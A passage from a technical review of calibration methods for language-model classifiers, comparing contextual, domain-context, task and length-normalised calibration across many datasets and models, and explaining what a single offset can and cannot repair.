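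2. Draw $L$ words at random, where $L$ is the average length of a text, and put them in the slot for the test input.
3. Read the label probabilities.
4. Repeat with new draws, 20 in all, and average the probabilities for each label.
5. Divide each prediction by these averages, as in contextual calibration.

The random texts stay on the task's topic but are ungrammatical, and they mix words from all the classes. They require 20 extra runs for each prompt, compared with three for the usual strings. On the four datasets used to check the sampling, 20 draws gave a stable estimate, and 50 unlabelled texts were enough to draw from. Anyone with 50 such texts could also run them through the prompt unscrambled, which is the idea behind batch calibration.

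The main tests ran GPT-J with eight demonstrations on each of 24 datasets and repeated each test with five random sets of demonstrations. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The averages below are calculated from the published score for each dataset.

| Type of task | Datasets | No correction | "N/A" | Random words from the task |
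|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and topic | 10 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Inference between two texts | 4 | 31.8 | 35.2 | 43.0 |
| Detection of hate, irony, stance and similar | 10 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 52.4 |
| All | 24 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 59.1 |

On detection tasks, "N/A" made GPT-J slightly worse on average, while words from the task added nearly 12 points. On the hateful tweets, the score was 32.8 with no correction, 36.4 with "N/A" and 61.2 with words from the tweets. The largest GPT-3, tested on 12 of the datasets, averaged 56.7, 58.6 and 64.3 in the same three conditions. The headline gains of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 therefore appear to be relative increases rather than points. Where the vocabulary caused little bias, the extra runs made little difference. On AGNews, GPT-3 scored 86.0 with "N/A" and 85.9 with random words.

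Domain-context calibration differs from the "N/A" method in three ways, and the experimenters measured the effect of each on GPT-J. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word improved the average. Using more English words improved it again, though the best number depended on the task, since tasks with longer inputs did better with longer random texts. Taking the words from the task rather than from general English gave another large improvement. On the hateful tweets, only this last change mattered, as GPT-J still classified most tweets as hateful however many general English words the experimenters used.

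The problem persisted with a larger model and with more demonstrations. On three tweet datasets, GPT-3's average was 47.4 with eight demonstrations and 48.0 with 16, while calibrating with random words from the tweets raised it to 61.8 and 63.1. With no demonstrations, calibrating with "N/A" lowered GPT-J's average on these datasets from 56.0 to 30.9, while words from the tweets raised it to 65.9.

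Changing the label words is another way to avoid domain-label bias, but it is better to keep informative labels and correct their bias. Replacing "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with "X" and "Y", stopped words from the tweets from biasing GPT-J towards one label and raised its uncorrected score. But "neutral" and "hate" scored highest once domain-context calibration had removed their bias, presumably because the model can use their meaning.

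Random words also reflect the mix of classes in the texts they come from. If most of the tweets were hateful, the random texts would contain many hateful words. Dividing by the random texts' score would then remove the true class frequencies, and the user would have to restore them.

### Inputs with two parts

Some tasks ask the model how two texts are related. In QNLI, the model sees a question and a sentence and decides whether the sentence contains the answer, which counts as "entailment". Zhou and colleagues found that putting "N/A" in both places, the obvious content-free input, biases the model towards entailment because the two strings match. Random words also did badly, and they suspect this is because a scrambled question and a scrambled sentence can seem related by accident, especially after real demonstrations.

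With one demonstration per class and no correction, Google's PaLM 2-S got 81.2% of QNLI right. The "N/A" correction reduced this to 56.9%, close to guessing, and domain-context calibration, which uses random words, reduced it to 65.6%. On CB, an entailment task with three classes, the "N/A" correction lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 29.6%, while domain-context calibration raised it to 65.7%.

The matching strings can't fully explain the clear loss of accuracy on QNLI, though. If "N/A" paired with "N/A" overstates the bias towards entailment, dividing by that estimate should push the corrected predictions towards "not entailment", but Zhou and colleagues describe them as biased towards entailment. The same inputs also helped the larger PaLM 2-L, which went from 64.7% to 69.7% with "N/A" and 69.0% with random words. Whether an input is suitable evidently depends on the model as well as the task.

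*Task Calibration* (Li, Luo et al., 2024) replaces the meaningless string with half of the real input, either the first text (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis). Neither text alone gives a model grounds for answering "entailment", yet Mistral 7B, an open model tuned to follow instructions, often gave that answer. On SciTail, an entailment dataset built from science questions, more than 90% of its wrong answers to full pairs matched the answer it gave to the hypothesis alone. The paper uses the term "preference bias" for this tendency to judge a pair by one half of it.

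Their correction starts from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They take the information that premise and hypothesis together give about the label, and subtract half of what each gives alone. For one label $y$, premise $x_p$ and hypothesis $x_h$, the terms inside the average are

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x_p, x_h)}{p(y)} - \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{p(y \mid x_p)}{p(y)} - \frac{1}{2} \log \frac{p(y \mid x_h)}{p(y)} = \log \frac{p(y \mid x_p, x_h)}{\sqrt{p(y \mid x_p)\, p(y \mid x_h)}}$$

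The prior $p(y)$ cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. Squaring the fraction removes the root and only doubles the logarithm. Weighting by the model's own probability, as the average in mutual information does, gives the score for each label:

$$p(y \mid x_p, x_h)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid x_p, x_h)^2}{p(y \mid x_p)\, p(y \mid x_h)}$$

Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.60 for the full pair, 0.70 for the premise alone and 0.80 for the hypothesis alone. The score for "true" is $0.60 \ln(0.36/0.56) \approx -0.27$, and the score for "false" is $0.40 \ln(0.16/0.06) \approx 0.39$. The answer changes from "true" to "false" because the model gives "true" a lower probability for the full pair than for either half alone.

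This also removes ordinary label bias inside the logarithm. If the prompt multiplies a label's probability by the same factor in all three runs, that factor is squared in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The factor remains in the probability in front of the logarithm, but with two labels it can change the answer only when both logarithms are positive. Unlike contextual calibration, the method computes a new correction for every test input, so 1,000 pairs take 3,000 runs instead of 1,003.

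Li and colleagues tested Task Calibration without demonstrations on 13 datasets of entailment, paraphrase and stance (whether a text supports a claim). It beat the uncorrected model on every dataset with all three models tested, and beat every rival correction on 12 datasets with Mistral 7B, 9 with Llama 2 7B and 10 with Phi-3-mini. The most striking result was on CB with Phi-3-mini, where the uncorrected model's accuracy was 39.3%, contextual calibration lowered it to 10.7% and Task Calibration raised it to 83.9%. CB's validation set has only 56 items, but a fall to 10.7% with three classes is too large to dismiss as noise. On QNLI, contextual calibration changed the three models' accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so the collapse seen with PaLM 2-S is not typical of that dataset.

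Task Calibration also introduces new errors. Li and colleagues report that on QNLI it fixed 61% of the original errors and that failures were rare. But the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, the model in their examples, rose only from 72.7% to 78.5%. Fixing 61% of its errors would have added almost 17 points, so if the figure is for that model, the method must also have turned about 11% of all its answers from right to wrong. One of their examples shows that the score penalises the right answer when each half of the input alone already leads to it.

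The method needs a two-part input, but a user can create one. To detect hate speech, Li and colleagues used the post as the premise and "the text expresses hate speech" as the hypothesis. On one hate speech dataset, Mistral 7B's score rose from 55.2 to 70.9 with the method, while no other correction raised it above 57.7.

### Labels of several tokens

A suitable string is not enough if the labels have different lengths, since each extra token lowers a label's probability. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* calls the resulting preference for shorter labels "label length bias". When Llama 3.1 8B sorted Yahoo questions by topic, it chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

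The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the $n$-th root of their product for a label with $n$ tokens. But this makes the model overpredict labels whose later tokens are easy to guess. For example, the token "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", and its high probability raises the mean for the whole label.

Contextual calibration without the root has the opposite problem. If a real input makes each token of a label twice as likely as the content-free input does, a one-token label gets a quotient of 2 and a ten-token label gets $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. A small difference per token, which may have nothing to do with the class, compounds with each token and can decide the prediction.

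Normalised contextual calibration takes the root first and then divides. With one content-free input $x_{cf}$, the score is

$$\left( \frac{P(y \mid C, x)}{P(y \mid C, x_{cf})} \right)^{1/n_y}$$

where $n_y$ is the number of tokens in label $y$. Both labels in the example now score 2. The root evens out the lengths, and the division removes the advantage of labels with predictable endings.

A deliberately absurd test shows all three errors. The researchers added the long opening passage of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth label to five sentiment labels ranging from "very negative" to "very positive". They then asked Llama 3.1 8B to classify a review that said a product had changed the writer's life for the better.

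| Label | Product of token probabilities | Geometric mean | Division without the root | Root, then division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "very positive" | 0.13 | 0.20 | below 0.01 | 0.81 |
| "positive" | 0.86 | 0.39 | below 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Passage from Dickens | below 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Only the last method picks "very positive", the correct label. The geometric mean favours the Dickens passage because the model has memorized it, and division without the root favours it because it is long.

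The full evaluation covered eight datasets with 4 to 150 classes and five models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt had five demonstrations. The content-free estimate averaged five inputs: the empty string, a single space, "N/A", "[MASK]" and "Lorem ipsum". Averaged over the datasets, the normalised correction beat the second-best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points of macro-F1, depending on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 63.5, against 54.2 for raw probabilities and 15.4 for division without the root. On DBPedia, division without the root scored 1.0, the same as a classifier that puts every article into one of 14 equal classes.

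The normalised correction scored lower than raw probabilities on AGNews (78.0 against 83.8) and on SST-5, a five-class film-review task (38.2 against 42.3). The researchers argue that five demonstrations cover all or nearly all the classes in these tasks, so the prompt already gives the model the possible answers and the correction only disturbs its predictions. The large gains came on tasks such as Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories and where the score rose from 37.8 to 59.5.

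With long labels, the root affected scores much more than the choice of content-free input did. In a comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, random words from the task scored 17.7 without the root and 65.6 with it, and estimates from real inputs scored 22.2 and 65.9. With the root, "N/A" and the other fixed strings scored only about two points lower.

Users can sometimes avoid the problem by renaming labels, for example from "very positive" to "great", but 77 categories of bank customer questions can't each be given a distinct single word. A single word can also be split into several tokens. Guo and Yuan found that Qwen3.5 splits "toxic" into "to" and "xic", and that three other models split "ancient". In one test, a model answered "ancient" for all 200 reviews, but a script that checked only the first token recorded none of those answers. It helps to run every label through the model's tokeniser before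 computing any correction.

### Signs of an unsuitable input

Disagreement between content-free inputs is the easiest warning sign to check. How much it matters depends on how many real inputs it affects. If two content-free strings give thresholds of 0.60 and 0.64, only reviews that score between those values change label, and the user can count them without knowing the correct labels. If many reviews change label, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of string.

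Agreement between content-free inputs is weaker evidence, because similar strings can share an error. "N/A", MASK and the empty string are all short, and all three produce a matching pair when they fill both slots of a QNLI prompt. A better comparison uses different kinds of input, such as random letters, random English words and random words from the task. A gap between the results for random English words and random task words suggests domain-label bias. Different kinds of input can also share an error. In Guo and Yuan's tests, random task words fixed no more of the cases where a model had collapsed onto one label than the three usual strings did.

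If the true classes in a batch of real inputs are about equally common, the correction should make the predicted classes more even. Another warning sign is that it doesn't. *RBCorr* reports a clear case where the predictions became less even, using the three usual strings and Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning. The correction raised accuracy by 6.6 to 11.8 points on yes-or-no questions, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14.0 points in each of four subject areas of MMLU, a set of exam questions with the options A to D.

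Before the correction, the model's answers to the social science questions were spread almost evenly across the letters A to D. The correction raised their distance from an even split from 0.038 to 0.386, on a scale where always giving the same letter scores 0.75, and accuracy fell from 69.7% to 55.7%. Corrections estimated from real questions changed accuracy on MMLU by less than one point, so there had been almost no bias to remove. A likely cause of the drop is that "N/A" replaced the answer options as well as the question, which would leave the letters with nothing to refer to.

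## Whether the correction improves accuracy

Contextual calibration improved GPT-3's accuracy on almost every task in the original experiments, often by ten percentage points or more. In most later tests, which covered more tasks and newer models, it raised accuracy only slightly on average, and on some tasks it lowered accuracy a lot.

### GPT-3 in 2021

Zhao and colleagues tested the correction on eleven tasks. Six are classification tasks: SST-2, TREC, AGNews, DBPedia, and two tests of whether one text follows from another (CB, with three classes, and RTE, with two). In LAMA, the model supplies a missing fact. In the other four, it copies a detail out of a sentence, such as the airline in a flight request. They ran the classification tasks and LAMA on GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters, and the copying tasks on models with 2.7 and 13 billion.

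For each task, the team fixed one prompt format and drew five random sets of demonstrations, without balancing the labels. The corrected and uncorrected models received the same sets, so a favorable set helped both. The table gives the largest model's mean accuracy in per cent, before and after the correction. The last row averages the gains on the six classification tasks.

| Task | No demonstrations | One | Four | Eight |
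|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 43.9 → 73.9 | 62.1 → 77.1 | 61.0 → 85.9 | 79.1 → 84.3 |
| TREC | 47.4 → 57.4 | 57.7 → 75.7 | 60.2 → 69.7 | 45.6 → 66.9 |
| CB | 30.4 → 48.2 | 50.9 → 51.8 | 45.2 → 60.7 | 59.6 → 65.0 |
| RTE | 57.8 → 57.8 | 62.9 → 62.8 | 58.7 → 60.4 | 66.2 → 65.5 |
| SST-2 | 71.6 → 75.8 | 93.3 → 94.7 | 93.6 → 94.3 | 95.6 → 95.3 |
| DBPedia | 22.0 → 59.7 | 79.3 → 85.3 | 84.6 → 86.9 | 82.3 → 86.9 |
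| LAMA | 23.5 → 30.1 | 48.9 → 49.0 | 62.0 → 61.8 | 63.8 → 63.6 |
| Mean gain, classification | +16.6 | +6.9 | +9.1 | +5.9 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 30.0%", but four results exceed that. On DBPedia, the largest GPT-3 gained 37.7 percentage points in accuracy with no demonstrations, and the smallest gained 35.7 points with one (from 25.9% to 61.6%). The other two were from the older GPT-2 XL, also with one demonstration. When the prompt included demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 gained about 14 points on average across the classification tasks, and the largest gained about 7. On SST-2 with eight demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 improved from 54.0%, barely better than guessing, to 82.0%.

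The full GPT-3 results contain 88 comparisons. The correction raised accuracy in 75 of them, changed nothing in 4 and lowered it in 9. The largest loss was 2.4 points, on a copying task where the uncorrected model already scored 97.9%. Most of the other losses also occurred where the model had little bias left to remove. On LAMA, for example, the largest model gained 6.6 points with no demonstrations and lost 0.2 points with either four or eight.

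RTE is different, because the largest model did badly on it and the correction still didn't help. The model's accuracy stayed between 57.8% and 66.2% on this two-class task, and the correction never changed it by more than 1.7 points. This is probably because the model couldn't tell the two classes apart well, which a better threshold can't fix. The smallest model gained 10.5 points on RTE with four demonstrations, but this only raised its accuracy from 44.0%, which is worse than guessing, to 54.5%.

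Zhao and colleagues also point out that the corrected small model beat the uncorrected large one by up to 19.3 points. That gap occurred on AGNews with no demonstrations, where the uncorrected large model scored only 43.9%. With correction, the large model scored 73.9%, higher than the corrected small model.

The correction also helped GPT-2 XL on most tasks, but it was more likely to lower accuracy there. With no demonstrations, it lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three of the six classification tasks. On CB, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 17.9%, or from 25 to 10 correct answers on 56 test items. Random guessing among the three classes would get about 19 right.

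To see how much a better estimate of the bias could add, the team built an "oracle" that uses labelled validation data to find the label weights, set by the diagonal matrix $\mathbf W$, that give the highest accuracy on that data. On AGNews with the largest GPT-3, contextual calibration came close to the oracle's accuracy. The content-free strings therefore gave nearly the best weights for the four labels, and the remaining errors needed some other remedy. But this result covers only one dataset, the same one the team used to choose its three strings, so the estimate should be at its best there.

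### 279 tasks and two measures of bias

The largest later test is *Beyond Performance*, which covers 279 English classification and multiple-choice tasks with about 264,000 test examples. Its ten models are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral 7B and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The prompts held from 0 to 16 demonstrations, usually with three random sets of demonstrations for each number. The researchers normalised for differences in label length, so label length is unlikely to explain the results.

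They measured bias directly as well as performance, because a correction can raise accuracy and still leave a strong preference for one label. Their first measure, BiasScore, uses the model's probabilities. The researchers ran 32 held-out examples through the prompt, averaged the label probabilities within each true class, and then averaged those class averages to get $\bar p_y$. This keeps an uneven mix of classes from looking like bias. With $K$ labels,

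$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} \left| \bar p_y - \frac{1}{K} \right|$$

The second measure uses the model's decisions. It is the relative standard deviation (RSD) of class-wise accuracy:

$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{acc} \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{y} (acc_y - acc)^2}$$

Here $acc_y$ is the accuracy on test inputs whose true class is $y$, and $acc$ is the accuracy on all test inputs. If a test set has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, and a model gets 50% of the "yes" cases and 40% of the "no" cases right, its RSD is $0.05/0.45 \approx 0.11$.

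BiasScore and RSD can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every input of a balanced task. Its BiasScore is only 0.05, but it always answers "yes", so its class accuracies are 1 and 0 and its RSD is 1. Suppose another model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on every positive review and 0.45 on every negative one. Its average is 0.70 and its BiasScore is 0.20, but every answer is right, so its RSD is 0. RSD also has a weakness, because it rises when one class is harder than the others.

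By these measures, the models had a lot of bias before correction. With zero or two demonstrations, the Llama 2 models all had an RSD of 0.6 or more, and the base versions were around 0.9. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-class task has an RSD of 1, and 197 of the 279 tasks have two classes. Eight demonstrations lowered the RSD to about 0.4, and adding more hardly helped. Instruction tuning lowered the RSD but often raised the BiasScore.

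Contextual calibration removed very little of this bias. It produced "little to no gains" in performance and sometimes made it worse, especially in instruction-tuned models. It also substantially increased both measures of bias in those models, and could increase bias in base models too. Domain-context calibration, which uses random words from the task's own texts, gave substantial gains with few or no demonstrations, but mostly failed on instruction-tuned models given eight or more. Fine-tuning on 16 labelled examples beat both corrections on the two models where the researchers tried it, but it takes far more computation and raised the BiasScore.

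The tuned Llama 2 models' uncorrected scores may be too high. Meta tuned these models on a collection that draws about a fifth of its examples from the same benchmark, so some of the tasks may have been in their training data. That would leave less room for the correction to raise the scores, but it wouldn't explain why the correction made bias worse.

The researchers suggest that "N/A" and strings of random words are too unlike the curated inputs that models see during instruction tuning, but they did not test this hypothesis separately. Consistent with it, they found that estimating the bias from the prompt's own demonstrations worked much better on tuned models. But real demonstrations also differ from "N/A" in other ways, such as containing the task's vocabulary. The hypothesis also does not explain why the base models, which had no instruction tuning, gained little.

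A direct test would be to estimate the bias of a base model and its tuned version, once from content-free strings and once from real inputs, and check whether the two estimates differ more for the tuned model.

### Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions

*RBCorr* comes close to that test. It applies three corrections to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, on ten datasets in which every answer is equally common. Each prompt has a one-line instruction and two examples. Four datasets ask yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, short stories, the properties of things and everyday situations. Two ask whether one text follows from another, with the answers 0, 1 and 2. The other four are MMLU subject areas.

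The first correction is contextual calibration with the usual three strings, and the second is batch calibration. The third, the paper's own, averages the log-probability of each option over 100 real questions, chosen so that each option is correct equally often, and subtracts these averages from all later scores. The reported result is the median over 100 random draws of questions. Using more questions, up to 1,000, helped little. Balancing the questions requires knowing their answers, which gives this correction an advantage over the others.

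The table averages the published results for each type of question. The first column of figures shows accuracy in per cent, and the others show changes in percentage points.

| Model and questions | No correction | Content-free strings | Batch calibration | 100 labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, yes or no | 69.5 | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| Base, inference between two texts | 49.1 | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
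| Base, MMLU | 60.7 | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Tuned, yes or no | 81.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Tuned, inference between two texts | 56.6 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| Tuned, MMLU | 64.6 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Calibrating with content-free strings improved the base model's accuracy on the first two types of question about as much as it had improved GPT-3's in 2021. Much of this gain was offset by a drop in accuracy on MMLU, where "N/A" probably replaced the answer options along with the question. Over all ten datasets, the average gain was 1.4 points for the base model and 0.9 for the tuned one.

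On MMLU, the tuned model lost less than a point while the base model lost 11. This doesn't fit the idea that instruction tuning makes content-free strings misleading, which would predict a larger loss for the tuned model. One pair of models can't overturn a result from ten, but it shows that calibrating with "N/A" doesn't always make a tuned model much less accurate. The tuned model's accuracy may have changed little because tuned models tend to give more extreme probabilities. If a model favours "yes" by three to one on "N/A", the correction only changes answers where it gave "yes" between 50% and 75%. A model that usually gives its chosen answer more than 95% has few such cases.

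The gap between the content-free and labelled estimates was widest on the short stories, where the uncorrected base model scored 59.0%. Estimating the offset from content-free strings raised this to 70.8%, and estimating it from 100 labelled questions raised it to 87.9%, slightly above the tuned model's uncorrected 86.6%. The content-free estimate therefore recovered only about two fifths of what an offset could gain on this dataset, compared with nearly all of it on AGNews in 2021.

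Accuracy can improve without the bias going away. On SNLI, one of the two inference datasets, correcting with content-free strings raised accuracy by 11.7 points, more than either of the other corrections did, but the distance between the base model's answers and an even split fell only from 0.333 to 0.304. On MNLI, the other inference dataset, accuracy rose by 8.7 points and the distance didn't fall at all. The correction seems to have replaced one uneven pattern of answers with another that was right more often.

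*RBCorr* also tests whether an offset measured in one setting works in another, using 12 models from three families. A transfer counted as a success if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Success was recorded for 65 of 624 transfers between prompts, 105 of 1,008 between models of the same family, and 200 of 912 between datasets with the same type of question. Because the bias varies this much, a gain in one experiment is poor evidence of a gain in the next.

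### Computer logs and collapsed classifiers

In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) tried the correction on the task of deciding whether five consecutive lines of a computer log show an anomaly. They tested two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral Small 22B, on four sets of 150 log excerpts, half of them anomalous. The prompt held no examples, two fixed examples, or the three labelled excerpts most similar to the one being classified. The combinations of model, set and prompt give 24 configurations. The researchers called a configuration degenerate if the model flagged fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the excerpts.

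The table gives the number of degenerate configurations out of eight for each kind of prompt, using the probabilities of the label words.

| Examples in the prompt | No correction | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three similar | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Contextual calibration reduced the total by only one. It helped a little with the first two kinds of prompt but unbalanced two configurations that similar examples had balanced. Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed preference for one label can't do what similar examples do, because the examples change with every input. That seems right, though similar examples also give the model information about the answer, which an offset can't provide.

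This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts how often the model flags an anomaly and doesn't report accuracy after correction. A configuration could become more accurate and still count as degenerate. The result for batch calibration is also odd. If the method subtracts the average log-odds, a configuration can remain degenerate only when more than 85% of the excerpts fall on the same side of their own average, which requires very skewed scores. In Guo and Yuan's experiments, batch calibration restored a balanced mix of answers in all 45 cases where a model had collapsed onto one label. Either the log data are unusual, or the two teams implemented the method differently.

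The study's main benchmark, which is based on the models' written answers, shows why balance is worth checking. With no examples, Mistral Small flagged between 98.7% and 100% of the excerpts in three of the four sets. Its accuracy on those sets was about 50%, but its F1 score was 0.67 or higher. Flagging every excerpt in a balanced set gives a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and therefore an F1 of 0.67.

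Guo and Yuan looked specifically for badly biased classifiers, so their results better show how the correction performs when bias is severe. They tested two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps, with eight demonstrations and 20 pairs of label words. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 collapsed cases and broke 2 of the 41 healthy ones. It repaired 10 of 19 collapsed cases in the ordinary models but only 6 of 26 in the diffusion models. On film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", the task Zhao and colleagues studied most closely, it returned all four collapsed models to a roughly even mix of answers, so the method still works for that task on newer models.

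Some systems choose new demonstrations for every test input, so the correction needs three content-free runs per input instead of three in total. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (Tan, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested this version on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, across eight datasets. The content-free correction did worse than the uncorrected model in some settings, while the paper's own method, which trains a small network on labelled data to predict the offset, never did.

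### Why the gains shrank

The choice of tasks explains much of the variation in reported gains. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* used 12 datasets for the largest GPT-3, and on these the "N/A" correction gained 1.9 points with eight demonstrations, compared with 5.9 on the six classification tasks from 2021. The comparison is rough because one figure is macro-F1 and the other accuracy, but a change of model can't explain the difference. The 2021 tasks mostly covered topics, question types and film reviews. The 279 tasks include 25 on toxic language, where the words in the texts can themselves favour a label, a bias that can't be measured with "N/A". This would also explain why random words from the task's own texts did better in that study.

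The gain from correction also depends on starting accuracy. In the 2021 table, the largest GPT-3 scored above 75% without correction in seven of the 24 classification results. Its average gain was 2.8 points in those seven and 12.4 points in the other 17, partly because a model at 95% can gain at most five points. A low starting score doesn't guarantee a gain, as on RTE, because the correction only helps with errors that come from bias.

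Newer models often score about as well without contextual calibration as GPT-3 did with it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* includes AGNews, the task with some of the largest gains in 2021. With five demonstrations, contextual calibration raised the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 83.8 to 84.0 and that of Mistral 7B from 81.2 to 81.5, but lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 88.8 to 86.5. GPT-J, the oldest model in the comparison, gained the most, from 67.3 to 70.7. Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 74.6 to 49.2, perhaps because one of the four labels was longer than the others and this version of the correction doesn't adjust for length.

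The biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3 also seem weaker or different in later models. *Beyond Performance* found that in two-class tasks, an uneven set of eight demonstrations had little effect on Llama 2 or Mistral until at least seven had the same label. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 leaned away from the labels it had seen most recently, the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias. A reversed bias doesn't in itself prevent contextual calibration from working, because the method doesn't depend on where the bias comes from, but there is less to gain from correcting a smaller bias.

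Adding demonstrations can also reduce the benefit of correction. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* found that the advantage of its length-normalised correction over raw probabilities generally narrowed as Llama 3.1 8B received more demonstrations. The correction also changed the probabilities less, which suggests that the model had already learned the possible labels from the demonstrations.

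The effect of instruction tuning on the correction is the least settled. Tuning was associated with worse results in the 279-task study and with smaller gains and smaller losses for Llama 3.1 8B, but the two studies used different tasks, prompts and models. Running the 2021 tasks and the 279 tasks on the same base and tuned models, with the same prompts, would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the tasks, but nobody has done this yet.

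## What subtracting an offset can and cannot repair

For a classifier with two labels, contextual calibration changes only how high the log-odds must be before the classifier answers Positive. The same is true of any correction that subtracts a single offset for the whole prompt, whatever input the offset comes from. There are therefore some failures that none of these methods can fix, and others that come only from a poor estimate of the offset.

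### One threshold for every input

Write $s(x)$ for the log-odds of Positive over Negative on a text $x$, and $c$ for the offset. The corrected classifier predicts Positive when $s(x) > c$. Because $c$ is the same for every text,

$$s(x) - c > s(x') - c \iff s(x) > s(x').$$

Subtracting $c$ from every score never changes which of two reviews scores as more positive. It therefore doesn't affect measures that depend only on the ranking, such as AUROC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. It also doesn't change the best accuracy any threshold can achieve, because the best threshold shifts by the same amount as the scores.

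An invented example shows what follows from this. Two prompts score the same five reviews, three positive and two negative, with these log-odds:

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2.0, 1.7, 1.3 | 0.7, 0.5 |
| Prompt B | 1.5, 0.9, 0.3 | 1.1, −0.2 |

With prompt A, every score is above zero, so the uncorrected model answers Positive five times and gets three right. But it ranks every positive example above every negative one, so any threshold between 0.7 and 1.3 would get all five right. Suppose "N/A" has log-odds of 0.3 with this prompt. Subtracting 0.3 moves the scores in the right direction, but all five stay above zero, so accuracy stays at three out of five.

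With prompt B, the uncorrected model classifies four of the five reviews correctly, and no threshold does better. One negative review scores 1.1, higher than two of the positive ones, so any threshold high enough to classify it as negative also misclassifies those two. AUROC is 1 for prompt A and 0.67 for prompt B, since four of B's six positive-negative pairs are in the right order. Comparing only uncorrected accuracies would favor prompt B, although prompt A's scores separate the two classes better.

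Prompt A has a misjudged offset, which a better estimate would fix. Prompt B has lost some information about the input, at least in the scores of the two label words, and an offset can't restore it. A user can distinguish the two problems by computing AUROC or trying every threshold on a labelled sample.

A balanced set of answers does not distinguish prompt A from prompt B. Suppose the user subtracts the mean of the five scores, which is roughly what batch calibration does. For prompt A the mean is 1.24, and after subtraction all five answers are right. For prompt B the mean is 0.72, and after subtraction the model gives three Positive and two Negative answers, which matches the true proportions, but accuracy drops from four out of five to three out of five.

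The argument holds only when the offset is the same for every text. Task Calibration computes a new correction for each text, so it can change the ranking. Contextual calibration can also change the ranking when the prompt uses different retrieved demonstrations for each text.

### Both failures in one medical model

In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) found clear cases of both failures in MedGemma, Google's open model for medical text and images. They asked the 27-billion-parameter version yes-or-no questions about images and rescaled the probabilities of "yes" and "no". When asked whether chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset showed no abnormality, the model called every X-ray abnormal at the default threshold of 0.5.

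Its AUROC on that question was 0.921, so the scores ranked the X-rays well. The team used labelled validation images to pick the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which was a probability of 0.005, or log-odds of about −5.3. With that threshold, the model recognised 94.5% of the normal X-rays and 69.6% of the abnormal ones in a separate test set. The average of the two rates rose from 50% to 82% without any change to the model.

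The best threshold depended heavily on the question. For whether an X-ray showed a support device, it was 0.899, or log-odds of about 2.2. The same model on the same dataset therefore needed log-odds offsets about 7.5 apart, a factor of nearly 1,800 in the odds. For 11 of the 13 findings, the best threshold was below 0.5.

On G1020, a set of eye images, the same model had an AUROC of 0.494 (95% confidence interval 0.437 to 0.551), which is no better than a random ranking. The three other models tested scored between 0.480 and 0.541. Moving the threshold on this dataset therefore only trades one kind of error for another. Since the thresholds came from labelled images, the experiment shows how much a good offset can gain on X-rays, but not whether a content-free input would have produced it.

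### Corrections that do more than shift

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, make the same argument about offsets and propose adding a slope:

$$\text{corrected log-odds} = w\, s(x) + b$$

Subtracting an offset is the case $w = 1$. With two labels, any other positive slope adds nothing, because $w\,s(x) + b > 0$ is the same condition as $s(x) > -b/w$, a threshold that an offset alone can set. A negative slope has a different effect because it reverses the ranking. In one of their illustrations, a model gets 30% of a two-class task right, the best shift raises this to 50%, and reversing the scores raises it to 80%. With three or more labels, positive slopes can matter too, because they change how much weight each label's score has relative to the others.

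Learning a slope takes labelled examples, which the method gets from the demonstrations in the prompt. It puts some of them in a shorter prompt, scores the rest as if they were test inputs, and repeats this with other subsets. On SST-5 with eight demonstrations, accuracy for Qwen2 7B rose from 24% to 44%, while corrections that only apply an offset reached about 25%.

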